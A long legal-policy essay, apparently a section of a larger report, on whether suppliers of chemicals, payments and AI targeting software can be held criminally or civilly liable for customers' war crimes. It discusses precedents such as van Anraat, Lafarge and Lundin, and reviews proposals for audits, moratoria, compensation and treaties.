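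Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Saddam Hussein's government thiodiglycol, which has ordinary industrial uses but is also an ingredient of mustard gas. The charges covered 1986 to 1988 (International Crimes Database, *Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat. v. The Netherlands*). At his 2005 trial, the presiding judge rejected the argument that Iraq would have carried out its gas attacks without him (Dawn, *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq*). The appeal court found he had known that Iraq could and would use the weapons against its enemies (*Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal*).

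The timing of his sales affected the rulings on both charges. The trial court acquitted him of complicity in genocide because he had sent the materials before the mass attack on Kurdish villagers, and prosecutors could not prove he knew that Iraq would use them for genocide, the Taipei Times (2005) reported. The appeal court upheld the acquittal on different grounds. On the war crimes charge, the Dutch Supreme Court found his participation intentional partly because he remained Iraq's only supplier of thiodiglycol after the 1988 gas attack on Halabja, which killed 5,000 people, according to JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009).

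Such dates mattered in a Dutch civil case. People seeking compensation for mustard gas attacks sued a company that had sold Iraq a different chemical, thionyl chloride. Newsday reported that the court cleared the company because Iraq's use of mustard gas was not widely known at the time. The chemical also had uses in pesticides and plastics, and the Dutch government was then encouraging trade with Iraq.

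The French cement company Lafarge kept a plant running in northern Syria during the civil war. It evacuated its foreign managers in 2012 but left its Syrian employees at work, and it paid Islamic State and two other armed groups through intermediaries. Justice Info's *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026) reports that in return the company got open roads, passes for its lorries and staff, raw materials, and protection from Turkish competitors. The defendants said they were victims of extortion, but the Paris court said Lafarge had "full decision-making autonomy" and could have closed the plant. It sentenced the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison.

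Financing terrorism is an easier charge to prove than complicity, because French prosecutors do not have to connect the money to a particular killing. Prosecutors could not readily use it against a company that supplies a state's armed forces. The separate inquiry into Lafarge's alleged complicity in crimes against humanity is a closer parallel, and it was still open after almost eight years when ECCHR's *Lafarge convicted of financing terrorism in Syria* appeared. (ECCHR is a Berlin human rights organisation that helped to bring the case.)

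An appeal court threw out the complicity charge in 2019, reasoning that Lafarge had paid to keep its plant open, not to take part in Islamic State's crimes. The victims replied that the law does not require an accomplice to share the killer's intent. They cited minutes of weekly security meetings and UN reports of crimes against humanity near the plant, according to the Court of Cassation's *Decision* (2021). The Court of Cassation, France's highest court, reinstated the charge. Mines and Communities quotes its explanation that knowingly paying millions of dollars to an organisation "whose purpose is exclusively criminal" is enough for complicity, even if the payer's aims are commercial.

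The Swedish case is the closest to military contracting, because the alleged principal offenders are a national army and its allied militias. Ian Lundin and Alexandre Schneiter were senior executives of the oil company Lundin. Prosecutors say the company demanded that Sudan's government make the army responsible for security in an exploration area that the army would have to seize by force. They allege that the two men understood, or were at least indifferent to, the unlawful way the army and militias would fight there between 1999 and 2003. Both men deny the charges, and one of their lawyers said that anything but a full acquittal was unthinkable (Johansson 2026, *Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom*).

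If the court accepts that indifference is enough for complicity, Swedish prosecutors could pursue executives who suspected what a customer was doing and did not care. The Lundin trial also shows how long and expensive such a case can be. It lasted 243 days (Stenlund, *Advokater i Lundin-målet har fått miljoner*, 2026), and the defence's bill came to as much as 800 million kronor, according to *Nu kommer nästa miljonnota i Lundinmålet* (Andersen, 2026). The judges had planned to rule on 3 December 2026 but needed more time to write the judgment (Stockholms tingsrätt, *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan*, 2026).

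### The elements of aiding and abetting

Under customary international law, aiding and abetting has three elements:

- **A principal crime.** Someone else must have committed a crime, though prosecutors need not have convicted or even identified that person.
- **A substantial contribution.** The accused's help or encouragement must have had a substantial effect on the crime.
- **A mental state.** The accused must have known that the help would assist the crime and have understood the crime's essential features.

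A contribution can be substantial even if the crime would have happened without it. If a company's software puts a family's house on a target list, the company cannot escape liability by showing that analysts would have found the house anyway. But the help must have had a real effect on the crime itself, so supplying the analysts' payroll software would be too remote.

General-purpose software raises a harder problem, because most of what an army does with it may be lawful. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia faced a similar one in the case of Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army, who had sent weapons and officers to the Bosnian Serb army. In 2013 its appeals judges acquitted him because he had not "specifically directed" this help towards crimes rather than the general war effort. That test would protect almost every software company with a military customer. But the court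 that upheld the conviction of Liberia's former president, Charles Taylor, rejected it, and so did other appeals judges at the Yugoslav tribunal in 2014.

Without that test, a product's lawful uses are no defence in themselves. Zyklon B and thiodiglycol had lawful uses too. But lawful uses make knowledge harder to prove, because a supplier can plausibly say it expected the customer to use the product lawfully. The French ruling on Lafarge helps prosecutors little here because it concerned payments to an organisation that the court regarded as exclusively criminal. An army at war is not exclusively criminal, even if some of its units commit crimes, so prosecutors would have to prove that the supplier knew about a particular unit, practice or series of attacks.

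### Knowledge and purpose

The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) sets a stricter test than customary law. Article 25(3)(c) covers someone who assists "for the purpose of facilitating the commission of such a crime".

Suppose a cloud supplier's chief executive learns that a military unit is using the service to find and kill people it knows to be civilians. The executive is appalled but renews the contract because it is profitable. Under customary law, the executive's knowledge would be enough. At the ICC, the defence would argue that the executive's purpose was to earn money, and that he or she would have been just as happy if the unit had stopped killing civilians.

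Lawyers disagree about whether this defence should succeed. Some say that a person who deliberately provides help, knowing exactly what it will do, has the purpose of helping, whatever the motive. Others point out that the drafters chose the word "purpose" rather than "knowledge". In a 2016 case about bribed witnesses, ICC trial judges took the stricter view that knowing one's conduct will assist an offence is not enough. The court has never tried a commercial supplier, so the question remains open for business cases. A cautious prosecutor would assume that the stricter view applies.

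Prosecutors could also use Article 25(3)(d), which covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose. The person need only know that the group intends to commit the crime, so the executive's profit motive would not matter. It would be difficult to prove that the officers in the unit shared a criminal purpose and were not merely careless or under pressure to produce targets.

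National courts apply their own rules. French law punishes anyone who knowingly helps another person prepare or commit an offence, so a supplier who would escape conviction at the ICC might be convicted in France.

### Which courts can try a company

The ICC can try only individuals, not companies. At the 1998 conference that adopted the Rome Statute, France proposed including companies, but many states had no corporate criminal liability in their own law and the delegates dropped the idea. The court can still try a company's executives if they are nationals of a member state or if the crime took place on a member's territory. Because Palestine is a member, an American executive could in theory face charges over a strike in Gaza. The court could not try an American executive over Minab unless Iran accepted its jurisdiction.

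France, the Netherlands, Belgium, Norway and Britain recognise corporate criminal liability, so their courts can try the company itself. Switzerland can also convict a company if its poor organisation makes it impossible to identify the individual responsible for an offence, a rule that suits large software projects. Germany does not convict companies of crimes but can impose administrative fines on them. Sweden is similar. In the Lundin case, prosecutors charged two individuals and also asked the court to fine the company and confiscate profits.

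The United States regularly prosecutes companies. In 2022 Lafarge pleaded guilty there and accepted penalties of $778 million, according to The Financial Express' *French cement maker Lafarge found guilty of financing jihadists in Syria* (2026). That conviction for supporting terrorists preceded the Paris judgment, which appears to be the first of its kind in France, according to IFHV's *The Lafarge Judgement's Influence on International Criminal Law* (2026). A federal prosecutor would be far less likely to charge a company for helping the Pentagon than for supporting terrorists.

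A court also needs some connection to the case. Van Anraat was Dutch, and the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that Dutch courts could try him for helping with crimes in Iraq and Iran (NJCM's *Supreme Court of The Netherlands*). Schneiter is Swiss, and the events took place in what is now South Sudan, but a lawyer quoted by Chang (2026), in *Lundin Oil Case*, attributes Sweden's jurisdiction to the gravity of the alleged crimes and a sufficient link between the case and Sweden. For a cloud supplier, the location of the servers might provide that link. Microsoft stored most of Unit 8200's intercepted calls in the Netherlands, so Dutch prosecutors would have a better claim to jurisdiction than most, if they had evidence of a crime.

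Victims may receive no compensation even when a supplier is convicted. The Paris court refused to admit 190 former Syrian employees as parties because it regarded financing terrorism as an offence against the public interest. The Dutch Supreme Court declined to rule on damages for van Anraat's victims, calling the matter "too complicated".

### When the military made an honest mistake

The first element, a principal crime, is the most serious obstacle in cases about wrong recommendations. The Rome Statute excludes criminal responsibility when a mistake of fact removes the required intent, as may have happened at Minab. The Statute does not say that the mistake must be reasonable. If the officer who approved a strike committed no crime, the software company cannot have aided one, however badly it designed the product.

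The more misleading the software, the more likely it is that the officer made an honest mistake, and the harder it becomes to prosecute the supplier as an accomplice. A programmer who rigged the software so that an unsuspecting officer would bomb a school could still be guilty as a principal, because the Rome Statute also covers a person who commits a crime through someone else who is innocent. The Statute has no equivalent rule for a programmer who was merely reckless.

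The officer could still have committed a principal crime by acting recklessly. Some lawyers count a reckless attack on civilians as a war crime, as the UN mission's finding on Minab shows. A supplier could then be an accomplice if it knew that officers were ignoring an obvious risk. But prosecutors would have to prove both the officer's recklessness and the supplier's knowledge of it, using records that the military controls.

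An attack can also be criminal when the software works perfectly. Michael Scharf and Isabelle Bazzy's *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (2026) describes a possible example. In late 2023 Israel used an experimental AI audio-analysis tool to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. Officers approved a strike despite internal warnings that it would require destroying several apartment buildings. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. Nobody misidentified Biari, so mistaken identity could not be a defence. A court would have to decide whether the officers knew that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. A supplier who understood that its tool would guide such a strike would face a greater risk of prosecution than one whose program confused two buildings.

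### A developer, a field engineer and a chief executive

Suppose an army uses a company's software to list suspected fighters. The company tests a sample of the names and finds that one in five is a civilian. It tells the commanders, who order attacks on everyone on the list without further checks.

The commanders may well have committed a crime, although even this is disputable. A defence lawyer would treat each attack as a separate decision with only a 20 percent chance of killing a civilian, which falls short of the virtual certainty about consequences that ICC judges generally require. A prosecutor would treat the order as a single act, and if the list has 1,000 names, the commanders know that about 200 of them belong to civilians. The prosecutor's approach seems more realistic because the commanders approved the whole list together, but no court appears to have ruled on a case like this.

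The developer wrote the scoring model a year earlier. This contribution was substantial because the names came from the model, but the developer did not know at the time how the army would use them. Van Anraat was acquitted of the genocide charge because of a similar lack of knowledge. The position changes if the developer reads the test results and then prepares a new version for the same commanders. Even then, Drosihn's acquittal suggests that a court should ask whether the developer had any real influence over the supply.

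The field engineer works beside the targeting staff and sees officers approve names without opening the files. A commander asks for a longer list, and the engineer lowers the required score, knowing that this will add mostly civilians. Of the three, the engineer is closest to the crime and probably knows the most about it. At the ICC, the engineer could claim that their only purpose was to do their job, so a prosecutor might prefer Article 25(3)(d). The commander's order would be a weak excuse, because a civilian contractor can usually refuse and leave.

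The chief executive has never seen the list but receives the test results and renews the contract. Tesch and Lafont were convicted for decisions at this level, and the executive, unlike the developer, can end the supply. The difficult issue is what the executive understood. An executive who reads a one-page summary stating that the model is "80 percent accurate" learns much less than one who reads a memo explaining that the army is attacking everyone on the list.

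Written warnings can settle that issue, especially if the company continues to supply the customer. Van Anraat's sales after Halabja helped convict him. Software companies are more exposed in this respect than chemical sellers because they provide hosting, updates and support every day, and each day's service after a warning could count as new assistance. Prosecutors could use advocacy groups' notices to Microsoft and Google as such warnings, but only for crimes committed after the companies received them.

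A company's policies can also be evidence. Bechrakis (2026) notes in *Code of War* that OpenAI replaced its general ban on military uses with narrower limits in 2024, and later clarified them after public criticism. A prosecutor could argue that a company that once banned a use had foreseen the danger. But foreseeing that some customer might misuse a model is far less than knowing that a particular unit is doing so.

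### Scharf and Bazzy's proposal

Scharf and Bazzy think courts could convict more of the people behind these systems without a new treaty. They propose adapting existing law in two ways.

The first treats targeting software as a "digital subordinate". Commanders must train their subordinates, prevent them from committing crimes and discipline them if they do. For software, training would mean designing and testing it to comply with IHL, and prevention would mean monitoring it and being able to stop it. Nobody can punish a program, so discipline would apply to the people responsible for it. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers and procurement officers as commanders, because they too influence which targets the system selects. These people could then be guilty if they should have known about violations.

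The second adaptation treats the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people who contributed to it as its accessories. Scharf and Bazzy rely on the ICC's 2014 conviction, under Article 25(3)(d), of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who had supplied weapons and support for an attack on the village of Bogoro. They compare his contribution to targeting software, which kills nobody itself but can be essential to an unlawful attack. In their view, a developer or commander who knows that a system carries a substantial risk of unlawful harm and goes ahead anyway could be guilty as an accessory.

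They reject a more radical idea, strict liability, under which prosecutors would not have to prove a guilty state of mind. They note that the Rome Statute requires such proof, and that convicting people of grave crimes without it would break with the moral basis of criminal law. They also fear that negotiating a new treaty could weaken the Geneva Conventions.

Scharf and Bazzy's best argument concerns the Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each name. Punishing only those officers would leave out the people who designed the system and the commanders who approved such a superficial check. Scharf and Bazzy also give the example of a developer who trains a model mainly on images of people of colour, out of a prejudiced belief that they are more likely to be terrorists. Blaming only the officer who trusted the result would be unsatisfactory.

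But the proposal still does not identify a principal crime. Scharf and Bazzy acknowledge that AI has no agency or intent. A program therefore cannot commit a war crime, and calling it a co-perpetrator does not supply the intent that an honest officer lacks. The same objection applies to treating the program as a digital subordinate, since command responsibility requires a crime by someone under the commander's effective control. A programmer also usually has no control over the software once the army is running it.

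*Katanga* also supports Scharf and Bazzy's argument less than they suggest. The judges found that Katanga knew the militia intended to commit crimes, not merely that crimes were likely. They acquitted him of rape and sexual slavery, although fighters had committed both, because the evidence did not show that these crimes were part of the group's common purpose. A standard based on foreseeable risk might have led to a different result. Scharf and Bazzy criticise a separate doctrine, the extended form of joint criminal enterprise, for convicting people of crimes that were merely foreseeable, yet they come close to the same standard by allowing convictions of people who "should have known" that the system bypassed legal safeguards.

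Prosecuting programmers in particular calls for caution, for practical reasons. As Scharf and Bazzy say, teams build these systems from millions of lines of code, and each member knows only part of the design. Errors can arise from interactions that nobody predicted. Prosecutors could find it easier to charge the engineer whose name is on a faulty change than the general who decided to skip the checks. Criminal liability for known risks might also discourage engineers from writing them down. Scharf and Bazzy expect accessory liability to remove the incentive to remain ignorant, but that seems doubtful as long as guilt depends on what a person knew. Courts can reduce the problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

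Bechrakis, more modestly, calls for applying existing concepts such as control and knowledge more precisely, and does not propose treating software as an offender. She accepts that lawyers did not develop aiding and abetting with such systems in mind. On her approach, most programmers would face little risk of prosecution. Prosecutors would concentrate on people who knew about a particular pattern of crimes and could have stopped helping, which in a software company usually means senior managers and sometimes a field engineer.

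## Proposals to make suppliers answerable

Criminal courts punish only people with a guilty state of mind, which most people who build targeting software will never have. Lawyers and campaigners have therefore proposed duties that apply regardless of state of mind. Some would apply before an army uses a system, some would bind the company that sells it, and some would bind the state after civilians have died.

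Two cases involving schools are useful for testing these proposals. At Minab, planners relied on an outdated database entry, and no public account shows that software recommended the building as a target. In the hypothetical lawsuit against an integrator, the system ranked a school fourteenth on the day's list, and the screen did not show that the database entry was ten years old.

| Proposal | Effect in the invented case | Effect at Minab |
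|---|---|---|
| Legal review before use | Could have exposed the missing date | Little, unless reviewers also checked the target database |
| Mandatory logs and audits | Better evidence for the parents | Better evidence for investigators |
| Moratorium on AI-based targeting | The system would not have proposed the school | Perhaps a slower campaign, but planners could still have chosen the building |
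| Pause after grave civilian harm | Too late for this school, but could protect others | Could have protected people during the following weeks |
| Company due diligence | The integrator might have tested how its screen handled old entries | Uncertain, because the product's role is unknown |
| Payment without proof of fault | The state would owe the parents compensation | The United States would owe the families compensation |
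| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Probably none, because an officer approved the strike | Probably none, because people approved the target |

### Legal review of recommendation software

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The ICRC's view that this duty extends to target-ranking software is the better one, because an army that uses a program to set the order in which its officers look at buildings has changed its method of choosing targets. A government that wants to avoid the review can argue that the software fires nothing and is only an intelligence tool, like a map or binoculars, but the treaty covers methods as well as weapons. The duty would not cover a program that schedules lorry repairs.

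In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) propose extra oversight for military systems that meet two criteria, which would avoid the argument about what counts as a weapon. The system must depend on AI methods that bring particular risks, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar terrain, and at least one of its AI functions must contribute to decisions or advice about lethal force, with or without human oversight. Their examples include Project Maven and Lavender. Confusingly, they call all such systems lethal autonomous weapons, although many only advise.

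The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but Assaad and Dorsey say the duty of review arguably binds them as customary law. They also think that the Gospel and Lavender could in principle have passed a review, and that the main problem was how officers used the systems and how many targets the systems produced. If reviewers assume that officers will use the software carefully, they will approve it even if officers actually spend 20 seconds on each name.

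Assaad and Dorsey suggest that states may need to repeat reviews as models change. They also want governments to demand proof of legal compliance before buying from a company. The state would still hold the legal duty, but a company that could not show how its product behaves would lose the sale.

In the hypothetical case, reviewers could have included a few old entries among the test targets and checked whether officers noticed them. This would probably have exposed the missing date before the war. At Minab, the faulty record was in a database from the 1980s, which would not be considered a new weapon, so reviewers would have had to trace Maven's data back to its origin.

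Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) explains that engineers struggle to apply formal verification methods to AI, so they rely on simulations and trials that only partly show how a system will behave. Data from one war may also be a poor basis for testing a system for use in another.

### Logs and audits

Human Rights Watch and the campaign group Article 36 want states to make targeting systems traceable. A useful log would record the age and origin of each piece of data, the model version, the ranking, any on-screen warnings and who dismissed them. It would also show how long the officer looked at the entry and what changes the company's field engineers had made.

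In the invented case, the lawsuit by the girl's parents depended largely on who had decided to leave out the date. A log that recorded design changes could settle that, though it would not have saved the girl. At Minab, a log could show whether Maven displayed the warnings about old data and whether anyone opened them.

Who holds the logs matters as much as what they record. The Pentagon and its supplier may both prefer that nobody reads an embarrassing log, so an auditor with a security clearance and no stake in the contract should hold a copy. The auditor would need to keep it for a long time, since Barakat waited more than six years to learn that Maven had detected the van he was travelling in.

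Countries that buy foreign systems can write these duties into the contract. Arguello's *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* recommends that governments buying military AI attend to auditability, communication about incidents and secure decommissioning. It also warns that buyers may become dependent on the systems they import. Poland, for instance, would have more leverage to demand access to Maven's logs before signing than after its headquarters relied on the software.

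### A moratorium and a stop rule

Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until states kept unreliable or unlawfully gathered data out of the systems, made the systems predictable and explainable, and limited their speed and scale to what human users can follow. Article 36's similar proposal would give people a right to keep their personal data out of targeting systems and require companies to protect that right.

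The phrase "as the basis" leaves a large loophole, because the Pentagon would reply that the officer's judgement is the basis for each attack and that Maven only informs it. To work, a moratorium would have to specify the functions it forbids, such as proposing people or buildings as targets and ranking them. It should still allow software that can only remove targets from a list, such as a program that compares old and new satellite images, which might have saved the children at Minab.

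A moratorium's effect on that strike is hard to judge. The building may well have been on a target list already. But US forces could hardly have struck so many targets on the first day without Maven, and a shorter list would have left commanders more time to check each target, if they had chosen to use that time.

Hudson accepts that armies will use these systems but would stop them after a disaster. His "civilian stop rule" borrows from software engineering, where some companies set an error budget, an agreed level of failure beyond which engineers stop releasing new features until they fix the problem. The military would have to suspend the system pending an independent review and explain publicly what part it had played.

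The timing at Minab supports the idea of a pause. The missiles hit the school on the first day, so a pause within the first week, even one limited to fixed sites with old records, would have come before most of the campaign's strikes.

But Hudson ties the pause to the AI system, and nobody outside the Pentagon knows what the AI did at Minab. Suspending Maven while officers kept using the same database would have left the known cause in place. It would be better to suspend the type of attack, whatever tools the staff use, until someone has checked the data behind it. The rule would also need an independent person to decide when the evidence of civilian harm is strong enough to trigger a pause, since the enemy has a reason to exaggerate civilian deaths and the commander has a reason to doubt reports of them.

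### What companies should do themselves

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set out what companies should do even where national law does not require it. Every company should investigate how its business may harm people, act on what it finds and explain what it has done. In wartime it should also respect international humanitarian law. The principles are not binding, so a victim's family could not sue a company simply for ignoring them.

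Under the principles, a company's responsibility depends on its connection to the harm. If it causes or contributes to the harm, it should stop and help to provide a remedy. If it is linked to the harm only through a customer's use of its product, it should try to influence the customer and consider ending the relationship if that fails, but it is not expected to compensate the victims. In the invented case, the integrator arguably contributed to the girl's death, because its screen hid the age of the entry. A cloud supplier that only stored the target list would be linked to the strike but would not have contributed to it, unless it had learned of similar strikes and carried on as before.

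In 2020 the UN's working group on business and human rights called for heightened due diligence in areas affected by conflict. Under this standard, a company should study the conflict and its parties, and consider how its product might affect the fighting and the people nearby. An integrator would ask how old the customer's target records were, how long officers would have for each decision and how it would learn of a wrong strike. Microsoft would have asked Unit 8200 what the unit planned to store before building it a separate area of Azure, instead of investigating four years later.

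Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that human rights law applies in peace and war and covers the development of AI as well as its use. Since that law mainly binds states, governments would have a duty to regulate companies while they are still building the software.

### European law and its military exceptions

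The European Union has turned some of these ideas into binding law, but mostly not for armed forces. Its AI Act of 2024 exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Lawmakers explained that defence remains largely a matter for member states and that public international law is a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

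The Act requires software that sorts job applications to keep automatic logs, and its maker must design it so that human supervisors can recognise their own automation bias. These requirements do not apply to software that ranks people or buildings for attack if its purpose is exclusively military. International law does not fill this gap, because it requires commanders to verify targets but sets no rules for the design of the interface they use.

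The word "exclusively" narrows the exception slightly. A company that sells one product to both hospitals and armies must comply with the Act for the civilian uses and may find it cheaper to keep the same logging in both versions. The exception covers AI systems, while the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. A provider that sells these models in Europe must therefore document them and assess serious risks from the most powerful ones. These rules do not require the provider to check how an army uses a model to choose targets.

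The EU's directive on corporate due diligence, also from 2024, mainly covers a company's own operations and its suppliers. It also covers the distribution, transport and storage of products, but not what buyers do with them. For weapons and other controlled goods, it excludes even distribution, transport and storage once a government has authorised the export. An integrator might therefore have to check the working conditions of the people who label its training images, but would not have to check the bombing that the finished system supports.

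A new EU directive on defective products goes further in that it expressly treats software as a product and has no general exception for military goods. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A family in the Middle East could rarely rely on it, though, because a European court might have to apply another country's law to their claim.

### Paying victims without proof of fault

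In a 2016 article on autonomous weapons, the American law professor Rebecca Crootof pointed out that such a weapon could do something terrible without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. She proposed that states be liable for "war torts", civil wrongs for which the victim need not prove a guilty mind. In 2022 she extended the idea to war in general. States would pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts, and war crimes trials would continue.

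This proposal would do more than any of the others for the families after either strike. They would have to prove the death and the state's part in it, but would not have to identify the officer who approved the strike, obtain the software's logs or show that a date on the screen would have changed the decision. Unlike the recipients of condolence payments, they would have a right to the money.

She also expects the cost to make armies more careful. A defence ministry that paid for every wrongly chosen building would have a financial reason to ask its supplier for better warnings. Critics could fairly object that the scheme puts a price on civilian deaths and that rich states might just pay it, though at present states often pay nothing.

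States are unlikely to accept such a duty soon, although compensation on a large scale can be administered. The UN Compensation Commission, which finished its payments in 2022, paid about $52 billion to some 1.5 million claimants for losses from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. But the Security Council imposed that scheme on Iraq after its defeat and funded it from Iraqi oil sales. The United States and Israel face no comparable pressure.

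Under the war torts proposal, the state pays, so the supplier becomes answerable only if the state can recover some of the money from it. But standard US terms for commercial products have long freed contractors from liability to the government for consequential damages from defects in items the government has accepted, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. A 1958 statute also lets agencies indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks.

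A different contract could divide the cost according to who made which decision. Suppose the state pays the girl's parents $1 million. The integrator, which currently pays nothing for omitting dates, might have to repay the state $300,000 if it had broken a duty to display them, but nothing if an officer had told it to remove them. The parents would receive the same amount either way and would not have to wait while the state and the integrator argued.

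### The treaty talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts or bans particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, after years of talks on autonomous weapons. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. On 21 November, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that it could be viewed favourably or unfavourably.

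Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank during the last night. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and by 3.30 a.m. a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had also been removed. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the main facts match the news report. Because the convention works by consensus, either Russia or the United States can block binding rules again in 2028.

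Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered either school strike, because people approved both targets. A narrow ban might encourage armies to add a hurried human approval to an otherwise automatic process. A treaty could avoid this by requiring informed human judgement, which would bring the worst uses of recommendation software closer to its scope.

The UN General Assembly has approached the subject more broadly. It took up military AI only in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, which counts decision support among the uses at issue. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges on military AI. The UN record shows that Israel, the United States, Russia, North Korea and Burundi voted against. Iran, where Maven helped to choose targets about three months later, abstained.

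*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that those exchanges took place in Geneva in June 2026 and dealt with targeting and decision-making tools. The Assembly's process therefore covers recommendation systems, but so far it has produced only discussion. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), most states wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured a working group open to every country. The United States, which had argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN grossly violates national sovereignty, did not attend. China attended and accused the United States of weak oversight of American AI companies.

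States that want binding rules could negotiate a treaty without the opponents, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty would not bind the United States, but it could still affect suppliers. Textron, an American company, stopped making cluster bombs in 2016, although the United States had not joined the ban. A treaty on targeting software could have a similar effect if it barred companies in member states from hosting, maintaining or buying systems that broke its rules.

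### Objections from governments and companies

Governments can argue that IHL already makes states and commanders responsible, and that extending the duty to companies would weaken it. The risk is real, because a defence ministry would want to blame a supplier after a strike like Minab, and officers might check less if they thought the company had already checked. But the duties cover different choices, since an integrator decides whether the screen shows that a record is old and a commander decides whether to act on it. Making the state pay the victims first would also prevent it from delaying payment by blaming the company.

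The need for secrecy is a stronger argument against publishing records than against keeping them. An enemy that learned which signals raise a building's score could hide its own launchers or make a hospital look like a headquarters. Restricting a log to auditors with security clearances reduces that danger, though each additional copy could be stolen. The public could still receive a basic account, as it did after the 2021 drone strike in Kabul.

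Commanders also worry about delay, with good reason when missiles are heading for a base, so a stop rule should exempt immediate defence. But Human Rights Watch argues that an army which chooses a faster method of attack cannot use lack of time to excuse missing precautions. Some safeguards also take almost no time. An officer can read a date in a second, and needs longer only if the date gives a reason to look again.

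Suppliers warn that they may raise prices or leave the market if they face open-ended claims, and small companies may be unable to buy insurance. A cap on liability for ordinary mistakes would address much of this concern, provided it did not protect a company that had concealed a known fault. Armies are not always worried about losing suppliers, since the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for insisting on conditions. At present, a careful company can lose a contract to a less careful one. After The Guardian's story, Unit 8200 reportedly moved its archive out of Microsoft's cloud and planned to transfer it to Amazon's. If every supplier had to keep the same logs and answer the same questions about misuse, an army could not avoid these requirements by changing supplier.
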